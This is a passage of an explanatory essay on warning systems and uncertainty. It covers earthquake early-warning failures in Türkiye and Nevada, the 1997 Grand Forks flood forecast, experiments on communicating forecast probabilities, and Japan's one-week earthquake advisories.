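If the system knew the coming shaking exactly, it should sound the alarm at 0.36*g*, measured as the acceleration at the building's natural period of swaying. Wu and colleagues looked for a simpler trigger that would closely match these decisions and arrived at a collapse probability of 0.6%, which few people would pick by intuition. That number depends on the assumed costs, but anyone who disagrees with the assumptions can change them and recalculate.

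ePAD can also handle decisions that don't fit a single threshold. An operator with ten bridges has 1,024 possible combinations of closures to choose from. In a fuller version of the method, the system can also consider whether it has time to wait for better data, and whether people could finish an action before the shaking arrives.

Münchmeyer, Bindi and colleagues (2021), in *The Transformer Earthquake Alerting Model*, went further and dropped the magnitude estimate. Their neural network, TEAM, takes raw recordings from any number of stations and produces a probability distribution of peak acceleration for each place of interest. It issues an alert wherever the probability of shaking above a chosen level passes a chosen threshold. A factory and a school could each set their own shaking level and probability threshold.

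The researchers trained and tested TEAM on 13,512 earthquakes in Japan and 7,055 in Italy. They compared it with a method that, like ShakeAlert, works from magnitude and location, and with a version of PLUM. TEAM did better than both in almost every comparison. For nearly any setting of either method, TEAM had a setting that caught more of the damaging shaking and sent a smaller share of false alerts.

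Both TEAM and the magnitude-based method used a probability distribution and a probability trigger, so TEAM's advantage came from better predictions, not from using probabilities instead of point estimates. For shaking of 10%*g*, lowering the alert probability from 50% to 20% gave TEAM an extra 2.3 seconds of warning on average in Japan and 1.2 seconds in Italy, compared with 1.1 seconds and 0.1 seconds for the magnitude-based method. TEAM's probabilities were well calibrated overall but somewhat overconfident at 20%*g* in Italy, the strongest shaking in the test and the level with the least data.

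These tests used recordings of past earthquakes, and the big public systems have kept to single estimates rather than exceedance probabilities. ShakeAlert's Version 3 went live three years after the TEAM paper with contours based on the median, and McGuire and colleagues mention "probabilistic formulations beyond the median" only as a future possibility. Israel's alerts depend on an estimated magnitude. Japan's national system, as Minson and colleagues described it in 2019, alerts a whole district when the expected shaking anywhere inside it passes a fixed level. Speed may be part of the reason. FinDer, for example, uses a default magnitude uncertainty of 0.5 because a full assessment would take too long. A low threshold on the median also captures most of the benefit of using probabilities, as long as the scatter is roughly constant.

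TEAM's hardest test was the magnitude 9.1 Tohoku earthquake, which struck Japan in March 2011. Münchmeyer and colleagues retrained the network without data from that year and replayed the event. Twenty seconds after the first P-waves arrived, TEAM and both of its rivals were still underestimating the strength and extent of the coming shaking. The largest movement on the fault began only about 20 seconds into the earthquake, and there are hardly any recordings of comparable earthquakes to train a network on. The version of PLUM, which passes on what nearby sensors have measured, gave the most correct warnings, though at short notice and with some false alerts. TEAM produced a full probability distribution for every location, but it assigned too little probability to the shaking that was about to arrive.

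## Türkiye 2023 and Nevada 2025: alerts that failed because the model was wrong

TEAM failed on the Tohoku earthquake only in a replay, but two public warning systems have since failed in live operation. In February 2023, Google's phone-based system estimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye at no more than 4.9. In December 2025, ShakeAlert sent alerts for a Nevada earthquake that never happened. Both systems acted on point estimates, but an ordinary error range around those estimates would have done little to prevent either failure.

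### A magnitude 7.8 earthquake estimated at 4.9

Türkiye had no national earthquake warning service for the public in 2023, but more than 70% of its phones ran Android, and Google uses Android phones as earthquake sensors. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes the method. The accelerometer a phone uses to rotate its screen can also detect a P-wave if the phone is lying still. The phone then sends a signal and its rough location to a server. By comparing reports from many phones, the server checks whether the shaking is a real earthquake and works out where it started and how large it is.

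The magnitude determines how far each level of shaking should extend, and so who receives which alert. In 2023 Google used the same two alerts as in California: a quiet "Be Aware" notification for light shaking and a loud "Take Action" alert for MMI 5 or more. Only Take Action overrides a phone's Do Not Disturb setting.

The earthquake began near Pazarcık at 04:17 on 6 February, when only a loud Take Action alert would have woken people. Google's first estimate, 7.1 seconds after the earthquake began, was magnitude 4.5, and its highest was 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. The system sent Be Aware alerts to half a million phones within 64 km. It sent only 469 Take Action alerts, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Nine hours later, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck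 near Elbistan. Google's estimate peaked at 6.3, and 8,158 phones got a Take Action alert. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

An error of 2.9 magnitude units changes the alert area enormously. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024), in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, give the formula that a separate phone app, Earthquake Network (EQN), uses to predict the intensity I at a distance of r km from an earthquake of magnitude M:

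I = 2.31 + 1.03M − 2.15 log₁₀ r.

For an earthquake 10 km deep, intensity 5 extends about 7 km from the epicentre at magnitude 4.9 and about 306 km at magnitude 7.8, which makes the second area more than a thousand times larger. Google's own formula may differ, but any reasonable one would give a very large difference between the two areas.

The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes that Google later gave. The algorithm followed each earthquake for only 10 seconds, but this rupture lasted nearly 80 seconds and ran along 350 km of fault. Some phones gave noisy readings. The Be Aware alerts also made phones vibrate, which disturbed measurements that might have shown the need for a stronger alert.

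A low first estimate was not unusual in itself. Other researchers replayed records from Turkish seismic stations through FinDer, one of ShakeAlert's algorithms, and FinDer's first estimate, after 7 seconds, was magnitude 4.4. But FinDer kept revising its estimate, which had passed 6.7 by 18 seconds, while Google's stayed low.

Google has since extended the window to 30 seconds, become more selective about which phones it uses and stopped Be Aware alerts from making phones vibrate. In a simulation of the Pazarcık earthquake with these changes, the first magnitude estimate is still only 4.6, but it reaches 7.4 after 24 seconds. The simulated system sends Take Action alerts to 10 million phones, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and Be Aware alerts to another 67 million. The simulation is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next large earthquake, because Google made the changes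 after studying this one. S-waves travelling at 3.5 km per second cover 84 km in 24 seconds, so people closer than that would have had to rely on the earlier, lower estimates.

Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", but did not publish its analysis with these figures until 2025. It did not answer the BBC's question about how the system performed in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake.

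### Would error bars have helped?

By a rough calculation, an error range around Google's highest estimate in 2023, magnitude 4.9, would have given an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 or larger a chance of about 1 in 20,000. Stogaitis reports that the median absolute error of Google's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over about three years. Suppose that in 2023 Google had put a normal distribution with a median error of 0.50 around each estimate. Half of all normally distributed errors are smaller than 0.674 standard deviations, so the standard deviation would have been 0.50 / 0.674, or about 0.74. Magnitude 7.8 is 3.9 standard deviations above 4.9.

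A trigger needs only the chance of harmful shaking, though, not the exact magnitude. The table below uses EQN's formula to show how far a loud alert would have reached under different rules. It is only an illustration and ignores how shaking varies from place to place.

| Rule for sending the loud alert | Magnitude that sets the distance | Distance from epicentre |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate predicts MMI 5 | 4.90 | 7 km |
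| At least a 10% chance of MMI 5 | 5.85 | 34 km |
| At least a 1% chance of MMI 5 | 6.62 | 83 km |
| True magnitude predicts MMI 5 | 7.80 | 306 km |

Using the distribution would have helped somewhat. With a 10% threshold, the alert would have fallen just short of Gaziantep and Kahramanmaraş, 37 and 39 km from the epicentre. With a 1% threshold, it would have reached both, but not Antakya, 146 km away, where shaking reached intensity 11. The 1% threshold would also sound the loud alert within 83 km of the epicentre whenever the system estimated magnitude 4.9, and nearly all of those alerts would be unnecessary. Because the assumed spread is the same for every earthquake, the rule amounts to a fixed safety margin, like the one for the levee.

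The distribution fails because errors in ordinary earthquakes don't reliably predict errors in very large ones. Most earthquakes stop rupturing within a few seconds, so a 10-second window captures them whole. The window cut off only the longest ruptures, which are also the most dangerous. Stogaitis puts the largest of the system's more than 18,000 detections at magnitude 7.8, so Google had no set of similar cases from which to estimate the error. Conformal prediction would not have solved this, because its guarantee holds only if the new case is of the same kind as the past ones.

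Better accuracy on ordinary earthquakes could even make the stated probabilities more misleading if the problem with the window remained, because the distribution would be narrower. With a median error of 0.25, the standard deviation falls to 0.37, and 7.8 is almost eight standard deviations above 4.9.

Designers can do more by asking where a model must fail. ShakeAlert's EPIC algorithm, for example, uses too little P-wave data from each station to measure a very large earthquake. McGuire and colleagues explain that Version 2 gave EPIC so much weight that the system's estimate for the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake could not have reached the true magnitude of 7.1 even if the data links had worked properly. Version 3 therefore keeps EPIC's estimates below 7.5 and relies more on the other algorithms as a rupture grows. Designers can make this kind of change without probabilities if they understand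 what EPIC cannot measure.

EQN used a different model in Türkiye and got much closer to the true magnitude. Its app reports the peak acceleration over three seconds, and its server converts the median across phones into a magnitude, using a curve fitted to past detections. EQN issued an alert 12.8 seconds into the Pazarcık earthquake, based on readings from 20 phones. The alert warned of strong shaking within 141 km, which under EQN's formula implies a magnitude of about 7.1. Antakya was just outside that circle, so users there received a warning of moderate shaking, about 60 seconds before strong shaking arrived.

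EQN's result shows that phones could supply enough information for a much better estimate of this earthquake, but one success doesn't prove that the method is reliable. Finazzi and colleagues calibrated the curve on few large earthquakes, and seismologists disagree about whether the first seconds of a rupture reveal its final size.

EQN then missed the Elbistan earthquake completely. Its Turkish users had risen from 33,000 to 225,000 within hours, and its servers were overloaded. A probability distribution over earthquake magnitudes, however wide, does not include the chance that the servers will fail.

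### A low estimate with a wide margin

A biased point estimate can still lead to good decisions if the alert threshold is low enough. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) fed records of the Turkish earthquakes through the unmodified version of EPIC that runs in ShakeAlert, as if the data were arriving live. They also simulated delivery delays, based on real data from the MyShake app, because an alert is useful only once it reaches a phone.

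EPIC issued its first alert for the Pazarcık earthquake after 4.6 seconds, with an estimated magnitude of 5.6. The estimate peaked at 6.7 after 12.6 seconds, which was still 1.1 units too low. EPIC tracked the first part of the rupture well, while it was on a smaller fault, but its short data window missed the later spread onto the main East Anatolian Fault. EPIC also treated the rupture, which was more than 300 km long, as a single point.

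With an alert threshold of MMI 3 or 4, almost everyone who experienced very strong shaking (MMI 7 or more) would still have received an alert. Some areas with strong shaking would have had up to 20 seconds of warning after delivery delays. With a threshold of MMI 5, 52% of the people who experienced MMI 7 would have received no alert. Antakya would have had no alert at that threshold, compared with roughly 25 to 35 seconds of warning at the lower ones. Gaziantep, close to the epicentre, would have had about 5 seconds at all three thresholds.

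EQN's formula helps explain why the margin was wide enough. Each unit of magnitude changes the predicted intensity by about one level, so EPIC's error made its predictions roughly one level too low. An alert threshold of MMI 4 is three levels below very strong shaking, which left room for that error and for some of the additional error from treating the rupture as a point.

Google's error was almost three levels, too large for the same remedy to work. If Google had sent the loud alert to everyone who got a Be Aware alert, it would have reached half a million phones within 64 km. That would have helped Gaziantep greatly, but not Antakya. A margin protects people only if it is at least as large as the bias, and before 2023 nobody had seen how this system performed in an earthquake of that size.

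The replay is also relevant to choosing between MMI 3 and MMI 4 as the threshold for public alerts in California. Marcou and colleagues found practically no difference between the two for people in damaging shaking. The lower threshold mainly sent alerts to more people in moderate or weaker shaking. In the Elbistan replay, for example, it extended the alert to Ankara, where shaking was only MMI 3 to 4. This suggests that MyShake could use MMI 4 without losing much protection in a large earthquake. The result may not hold everywhere, because it comes from two earthquakes with large early estimates.

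Google now has a middle alert level, which *Android early earthquake warnings* calls "Be Ready". It goes to people expected to experience MMI 4 in a "significant" earthquake and may override Do Not Disturb. This lowers the threshold for an alert that could wake someone, though a system that estimated magnitude 4.9 might not classify the earthquake as significant.

### The alert for an earthquake that did not happen

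Just after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on. ShakeAlert uses some sensors in Nevada because people in California can feel Nevada earthquakes.

The estimate itself did not look uncertain. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), which the system produced automatically five minutes later, gives the initial, peak and final magnitude estimates as 5.9. It lists predicted shaking of MMI 5 in Carson City and MMI 4 in Reno.

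After the alert went out, staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data, found that there was no earthquake and removed the reported quake from the website. Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, described this as standard procedure in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). He also said that the four sensors ShakeAlert needs for an alert are about 20 km apart. Requiring four sensors guards against trucks, construction work and other local noise, which often shake one sensor but rarely shake four distant ones at once.

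That safeguard made the alert look credible even to officials. On the first day, they said at least four stations had detected ground motion, and ShakeAlert's Robert de Groot suggested something might have happened in the field, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. In a letter to the USGS, five members of Congress asked why several stations would report shaking when none had occurred (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

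The answer came in USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), published on 13 January. The system had used data from five stations:

- Three gave false readings because of malfunctioning communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres.
- One had a faulty seismometer.
- One, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

Preliminary findings in December had pointed to a faulty power system at one Nevada station. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the malfunctioning station had caused transmission problems and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

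### Five stations but three causes

Agreement among five stations would be strong evidence if the stations failed independently. But when one communications fault can corrupt three stations together, the second and third false readings add almost nothing to the first. The alert had three separate causes, fewer than the four-station minimum.

The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose an earthquake of this size starts near Carson City once in 30 years, so the chance that one starts in a given ten-second window is about 1 in 100 million. Suppose also that a station is 100 times as likely to trigger during such an earthquake as at other times. Five independent triggers multiply the odds by 100 five times, or by 10 billion, which makes them 100 to 1 in favour of an earthquake, a probability of 99%. If three of the triggers count as only one, the odds are multiplied by only one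 million, which makes them 100 to 1 against, a probability of about 1%.

A system that treated the stations as independent would therefore have calculated a 99% probability of an earthquake that never happened, and a probability trigger would not have stopped the alert. It might have made the mistake harder to notice, because a figure of 99% looks like the result of a careful check.

Error bars on the magnitude would not have helped either. A distribution centred on 5.9 describes how large the earthquake may be if there is one. The probability that matters for an alert is

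P(strong shaking) = P(the earthquake is real) × P(strong shaking, if it is real).

If the predicted median in Carson City was MMI 5, the ground-motion errors that McGuire and colleagues measured imply a 25% to 31% chance of strong shaking in a real earthquake. The overall probability of strong shaking is almost the same if there is a 99% chance that the earthquake is real, but falls to about 0.3% if there is a 1% chance. A system that assumes the earthquake is real can therefore misjudge the danger even if it estimates the range of possible shaking in detail.

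Google's vibrating phones are another example of a shared fault. A server can protect itself against a few bad phones by taking the median of many readings, as EQN does. But the median doesn't help when one alert makes most of the phones vibrate at once, and neither does adding more phones if they vibrate too.

One remedy is to require stations that don't share a communications link, power supply or other likely point of failure. If ShakeAlert had counted the three stations with the communications fault as one, it would not have reached its minimum of four stations. Another is to check the alert against a different kind of sensor. ShakeAlert's satellite-positioning stations send their data by largely separate routes, and McGuire and colleagues note that these data arrived normally during the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake, when the seismic data were delayed. But ShakeAlert currently uses the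 satellite data only to raise its magnitude estimate for the largest earthquakes, not to reject a false estimate of magnitude 5.9.

Stricter checks delay alerts, and in some places the delay would lead to deaths. The sensors near Elbistan were sparse, so in the replay EPIC took 10.4 seconds to get its four triggers. About 30% of the alerts for people who experienced severe shaking arrived after the S-waves. Requiring four fully independent stations would make such delays longer. Nevada's false alert was the first of its kind since public alerts began in 2019, and by MyShake's count there were more than 170 real alerts in that period. At that rate, delaying the alert by another second or two in every real earthquake could easily do more harm than the false alerts it prevented. It is better to use checks that add almost no delay, such as discarding data from a link that is already showing faults.

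After the alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. The USGS said in January that its safeguards were insufficient and that it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping alerts extremely fast. It did not give the new rules or a date for them. More stations could ease the conflict between speed and independence, because the system would not wait as long for a fourth reliable station. University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports that the university's seismologists and the USGS plan to extend ShakeAlert to the state and will ask Congress for construction money in the 2028 fiscal year.

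## The Grand Forks flood and tests of telling people the odds

A flood forecast can come weeks ahead, whereas an earthquake alert gives people seconds to respond. The longer warning leaves time to prepare, but also to misread the forecast. In spring 1997, Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, across the Red River in Minnesota, spent more than six weeks expecting a crest of about 49 feet. The river rose above 54 feet and flooded nearly 90% of the area. The National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, put the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributed no deaths directly to the flood.

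### Six weeks at 49 feet

The figure of 49 feet came from an outlook, a long-range estimate that the National Weather Service issued before the snow melted. According to *Forecasting Methodology*, part of the service's survey of the disaster, hydrologists ran a river model twice, each time assuming an ordinary spring warm-up. They got 47.5 feet when they assumed no more rain or snow and 49 feet when they assumed a normal amount, so neither run covered a wet spring.

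The higher figure was therefore roughly a median. At East Grand Forks, the river reached or passed it in 6 of the 12 years with an outlook from 1980 through 1997. But many people interviewed for the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the survey, took the two figures as the lowest and highest possible crests. They thought 49 feet was the worst case, although the river had about an even chance of going higher.

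In *Who decides?* (1999), political scientist Roger Pielke studied the decisions made that spring. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes his account of interviews with local decision makers in May 1997. Some had taken the outlook to mean exactly 49 feet, some had treated that figure as a maximum, and others had allowed for errors ranging from 1 to 6 feet. They couldn't check these interpretations against the outlook because it included no margin of error.

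The previous record made the 1997 forecast of 49 feet seem safer than it was. In 1979 the service had also forecast 49 feet, the river had crested at 48.8, and the city had survived. Forecasters in 1997 thought a figure above the record would alarm people. Many residents instead concluded that the flood would be only 0.2 feet higher than one they had already survived. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added a 3-foot buffer and prepared for 52 feet.

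The National Weather Service kept a log of what it told the public as the river rose.

| Date in 1997 | River level (feet) | Crest the service gave (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | – | 49, with normal precipitation |
| 6 April, after a blizzard | 35.7 | 49 |
| 14 April | 43.7 | 50 |
| 17 April, 12:15 p.m. | 49.6 | 50 to 50.5 |
| 17 April, 9:25 p.m. | 50.9 | 51.5 to 52 |
| 18 April, 9:05 a.m. | 52.0 | 53 |
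| 18 April, 7:50 p.m. | 52.6 | 54 |

The 49-foot forecast hid changes in both directions. On 3 April the model suggested that the crest might be well below 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure. Two days later a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. The forecasters kept 49 feet and dropped the words "with normal precipitation", because that much had already fallen. They did not work out the storm's effect until 14 April, partly because it had knocked out communications and they had to wait for an aircraft to survey the snow. Residents expected the figure to rise at once if the blizzard mattered, so when it didn't, they had reason to think the service had assessed the storm and found it harmless.

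Each of the late revisions was only half a foot to a foot higher than the last, so crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" to the levees. By the time they knew that would not be enough, it was too late to move people and equipment to the places they could still save. Levees on both sides of the river failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet.

### The chance of overtopping

The service could have given officials a rough probability without a better model. Pielke and the National Research Council both cite past errors of about 10%, or 5 feet on a 49-foot forecast. Neither specifies whether that is a typical error or close to a limit, and the probability depends considerably on which it is.

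Suppose the errors follow a normal curve around 49 feet. If 10% is one standard deviation, 4.9 feet, then a 52-foot defence is 0.61 standard deviations above the median, and the probability that the water rises above it is 27%. If 10% is two standard deviations, the probability falls to 11%. Some of the levees were lower, at a little over 51 feet according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009). For a 51-foot levee, the two probabilities are 34% and 21%.

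Even the lowest of these would have justified heavy spending. With $3.6 billion at stake, an 11% chance of overtopping meant an expected loss of about $400 million, so a measure that could have prevented a tenth of the damage would have been worth up to $40 million. These figures are somewhat too high, because a smaller flood would have done less damage. Officials could have used such an estimate in February, when they still had time to build a second line of levees or decide which neighbourhoods to give up. Fargo, upstream, sacrificed some streets to save the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything.

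East Grand Forks's mayor, Lynn Stauss, made a similar point ten years later in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood*. "We relied on that prediction," he said, adding that residents would have been better prepared if the service had stressed its uncertainty. He was speaking with hindsight, and users gave less clear-cut answers in interviews just after the flood. Some wanted a probability distribution and some wanted a single best estimate. Others wanted a range but said they would use only the top of it, or wanted one only if it was no more than about two feet wide, which required more precision than the forecasters had.

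Pielke thought local officials should choose how much risk to run. The service had in effect made that choice for them by giving one number, and they had let it. He also advised communities to depend less on forecasts. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, criticised both sides for fixing on the most likely outcome and recommended that decision makers think through the worst case in advance. That advice is useful for planning an evacuation, but officials deciding how high to build need at least a rough probability, because a higher flood is always possible.

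A plain sentence worked better than the number for getting people to buy flood insurance. On 18 March, a representative of the service told a press conference in Washington to expect "more water than you've ever seen before", and purchases of flood insurance rose sharply. Homeowners could act on that warning alone, but engineers raising a levee needed to know how many feet of water to expect.

### New outlooks, and the errors they left out

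The survey recommended stating the probability that a river would rise above a given level, and the service did so. It replaced the two runs with an ensemble that starts from current snow, soil and river conditions and applies the weather of each past year in turn. According to MPR News, the service had 57 such runs in April 2009 for the Red River at Fargo and neighbouring Moorhead. The most likely crest was 38 to 40 feet, but a repeat of 1975's heavy rain would have raised the river to nearly 47 feet.

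The National Weather Service's outlooks now list the chance of passing each flood stage. In March 2018, the service gave Grand Forks a 6% chance of major flooding, compared with 11% in the historical record (National Weather Service, 2018). A reader who saw only the 6% might worry, but the comparison shows that the risk was lower than usual that year. The service also began telephoning emergency managers directly, which it had rarely done in 1997.

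The change was slower for short-range forecasts. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) found that emergency managers still received a single expected water level for each of the next four days. These forecasts could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, more so at longer lead times.

The main fault in the 1997 forecast was in the *rating curve*, and weather scenarios alone would not have revealed it. A river model calculates how much water will flow past a town, and forecasters use the rating curve, a graph based on earlier measurements, to convert that flow into a height. The measurements at East Grand Forks stopped near the 1979 record, so the software extrapolated the rest of the curve. The Army Corps of Engineers had a different curve from a project it never built, and that curve turned out to be more accurate.

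The survey's hydraulic analysis broke down a 3.8-foot gap between the height calculated from the model's flow and the actual crest:

- About 2 feet came from the flatness of the river. On such a river the water can keep rising after the flow has begun to fall, so one flow can go with several heights.
- Bridges that held back the water added 0.8 feet.
- The model missed the peak flow, which accounted for 0.4 feet.
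- The analysts could not explain the remaining 0.6 feet.

The first two items would have affected every weather scenario in much the same way. Fifty-seven runs through the same faulty rating curve would all have come out too low, and their spread would not have shown the error. This is model error again, as in the Turkish earthquake estimates. A margin based on past forecast errors does better, because those errors include mistakes in the rating curve as well as in the assumed weather. For this sort of reason, the National Research Council's workshop recommended using the outlooks' past performance alongside the new probabilities. Such a margin is still an extrapolation, since no earlier flood in the record had been as high.

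Fargo's experience suggests that the early probabilities were too narrow. In 2009 the river there reached a record 40.8 feet, which surprised the cities. The service had given that level about a 5% chance, according to MPR News' *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions* (2013). That alone is weak evidence, because a 5% event should happen about one year in 20. But in 2013 the service forecast a crest between 38 and 42 feet, with a 50% chance of topping 40, and the river peaked at a little over 33 feet, according to MPR News' *Why was the Fargo flood forecast off by so much?* (2013). MPR News attributed both errors to the model's poor handling of water that soaks into the ground or stands in marshes.

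In 2013, Fargo put out more than 100,000 sandbags and built miles of clay levees, and the water did not reach them. The city's flood engineer, April Walker, told Insurance Journal (2013) that it was "way better to be prepared". She was right given the stated odds, since most of the city was protected only to 38 feet, but those odds were wrong.

### The road-salting game

Grand Forks shows what can happen when people aren't given a probability, but not whether they would have used one well. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, tested how well people use probabilities with a game in which the right answer is known. Each player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Every day the player sees a forecast of the overnight low and decides whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If the player doesn't salt and the temperature falls below freezing,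 the company pays a $6,000 penalty.

The cost-loss ratio is $1,000 / $6,000, or about 17%. On a night with a 30% chance of freezing, going without salt costs $1,800 on average, so the player should salt even though the roads will probably stay clear. Players who see only a forecast low slightly above freezing can't tell whether that chance is 30% or 10% without guessing how far off the forecast tends to be.

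Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, gave some players only a temperature forecast. Others also got an estimate of its uncertainty, advice on whether to salt, or both. Players who saw the uncertainty salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't have. They also trusted the forecast more. Less accurate forecasts made players who saw only the temperature reluctant to act, but had a weaker effect on those who also saw the uncertainty. Advice alone did not help, but advice combined with a probability led to the best decisions.

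That last result bears on how a system should issue warnings. Players who always followed advice based on the cost-loss rule would have done as well as anyone could, but they did not always follow it. A player who is told to salt and then sees no ice may think the advice was wrong, while one who was also told "30%" can see why it was reasonable.

An earlier version of the game gives some support to the simple safety margin. In 2006, Roulston and colleagues found that players made better decisions when they saw the chance of freezing. Players also did better when they saw only the temperature forecast's usual error and how often the temperature fell within it. Past outlooks could have given Grand Forks roughly the same information.

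*Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar benefit among Exeter undergraduates, who picked the most probable temperature outcome up to five days ahead for a cash reward. Those who saw uncertainty information chose better on average, and they answered faster from a graph than from a table. However, the task tested whether they could read a forecast, not whether they would pay to guard against an unlikely disaster.

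Students may be unusually comfortable with numbers. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds asked whether other people can also use probabilities. Grounds and Joslyn published two road-salting experiments from this line of work in 2018. Everyone except people with extremely low numeracy made better decisions with probabilities, and no group made worse ones. In a 2022 review of the wider literature, Ripberger and colleagues also concluded that ordinary people can use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully.

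### Numbers that people misjudge

The way a risk is presented can change how people respond to it, even when the risk stays the same or moves in the opposite direction. In 1997, Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. They seem to have reacted to the larger count. Words are not a reliable substitute for numbers, because different readers take "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%.

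Low probabilities pose a greater problem for safety warnings. A 2% chance of a catastrophe can be well above the cost-loss ratio, yet a person who sees "2%" may reasonably take it to mean "this won't happen". A plain instruction to leave might protect that person better. A warning could also state how much the risk has risen. Stone and colleagues found in 1994 that people would pay more for safer tyres when they saw the relative risk of a blow-out instead of the absolute risk. LeClerc and Joslyn reported in 2012 that odds-ratio forecasts, which compare the chance with its usual level, increased precautionary action for extreme weather. But a risk can rise tenfold and still be too small to act on, so the comparison can also make people overreact. The 2018 outlook for Grand Forks avoids this by printing the current and historical percentages side by side.

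The road-salting game mostly doesn't address this problem. Its players make the same decision many times, soon see the result, and know exactly what salt and ice will cost them. A town facing a record flood decides once, and nobody knows how large the loss will be. The experiments are good evidence that people can act on a probability when the costs are clear, but weaker evidence about how a family decides whether to leave home.

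### False alarms and trust

Roulston and Smith's case for a higher threshold depends on false alarms making people less willing to comply. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this with 354 students in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. A decision aid told the students when to salt, and the researchers varied its false alarm rate. Some students also saw a probability.

Players did worse when the false alarm rate was very high, as the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), which carries a press release on the study, describes the effect as significant but moderate. Players also did worse when the rate was very low, probably because the advice then missed nights when salt was worth buying.

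Lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality, while adding a probability improved both. This weakens the case for raising a threshold to protect trust. A small increase would lead to more missed events without noticeably improving compliance, and a large one would lead to too many. Publishing the probability does not add any missed events.

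Some warnings can't carry a useful probability, however, because the alarm itself is faulty. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, sirens meant to warn of a dam failure upstream have repeatedly gone off by mistake. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and waited, but "nobody's coming up". Another resident said that if the alarm sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real, though she recognised that this was probably the wrong decision.

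Carnation's experience looks different from Israel's, where the public remained willing to follow earthquake alerts after a false one, probably partly because Carnation's false alarms were repeated. The cause of a false alarm may matter too. People can accept that a forecaster sometimes warns of a flood that stops short, but a siren that goes off when nothing is wrong with the dam gives them no reason to think the next warning will be better. Stating a probability helps explain why a forecast was wrong, but the operator has to repair a faulty siren.

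### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan has tried announcing a low probability to millions of people. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki, in the southwest, at the edge of the Nankai Trough. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more have repeatedly struck along the trough and sent tsunamis onto what is now a heavily populated coast. Under rules in force since 2019, an earthquake of about magnitude 7 or more on the trough's plate boundary leads to a public advisory. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued the first such advisory on the evening of the Miyazaki earthquake.

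The agency put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake within a week at about one in several hundred, several times the usual level. It based the estimate on a worldwide count of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, of which six (0.4%) were followed within seven days by one of magnitude 8 or more in the same area.

Here a probability threshold would have led to the same advisory as the magnitude threshold, because the count gives every qualifying earthquake the same 0.4% probability. Seismologists can measure an earthquake fairly well once it has happened, but they are uncertain about what comes next. The probability is useful after the advisory, when people choose what to do.

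The government asked residents to go on with their lives while checking their supplies and evacuation routes. This fits the cost-loss rule, under which a precaution against a 0.4% chance of harm is worthwhile if it costs less than about 1/240 of the harm it would prevent. Keeping shoes and a torch by the bed easily passes that test. Moving a whole coastal population for a week probably would not, though moving only the people who could not outrun a tsunami might.

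Many people and organisations did more than check their supplies. Shoppers bought up bottled water and rice, some resorts closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays, trains slowed on part of the Tokyo-Osaka line, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. No larger earthquake followed, and the special call for caution ended after a week.

A magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to another advisory on 9 December 2025, the first under a separate scheme for the coasts of Hokkaido and northeastern Honshu. This time the stated chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake was about 1 in 100, and again the week passed without one.

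Neither outcome counts against the stated odds. At 0.4%, a great earthquake would follow about one advisory in 240, and at 1%, about one in 100. Almost every advisory that people in Japan receive will therefore look like a false alarm. Raising the magnitude threshold would not change this much, and the agency can hardly wait for better evidence when the danger is greatest in the first days. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating the odds each time should help preserve trust, but their players saw the roads freeze often enough to learn that the warnings were worth heeding, while most people in Japan will have to trust the 1 in 100 figure without that experience.

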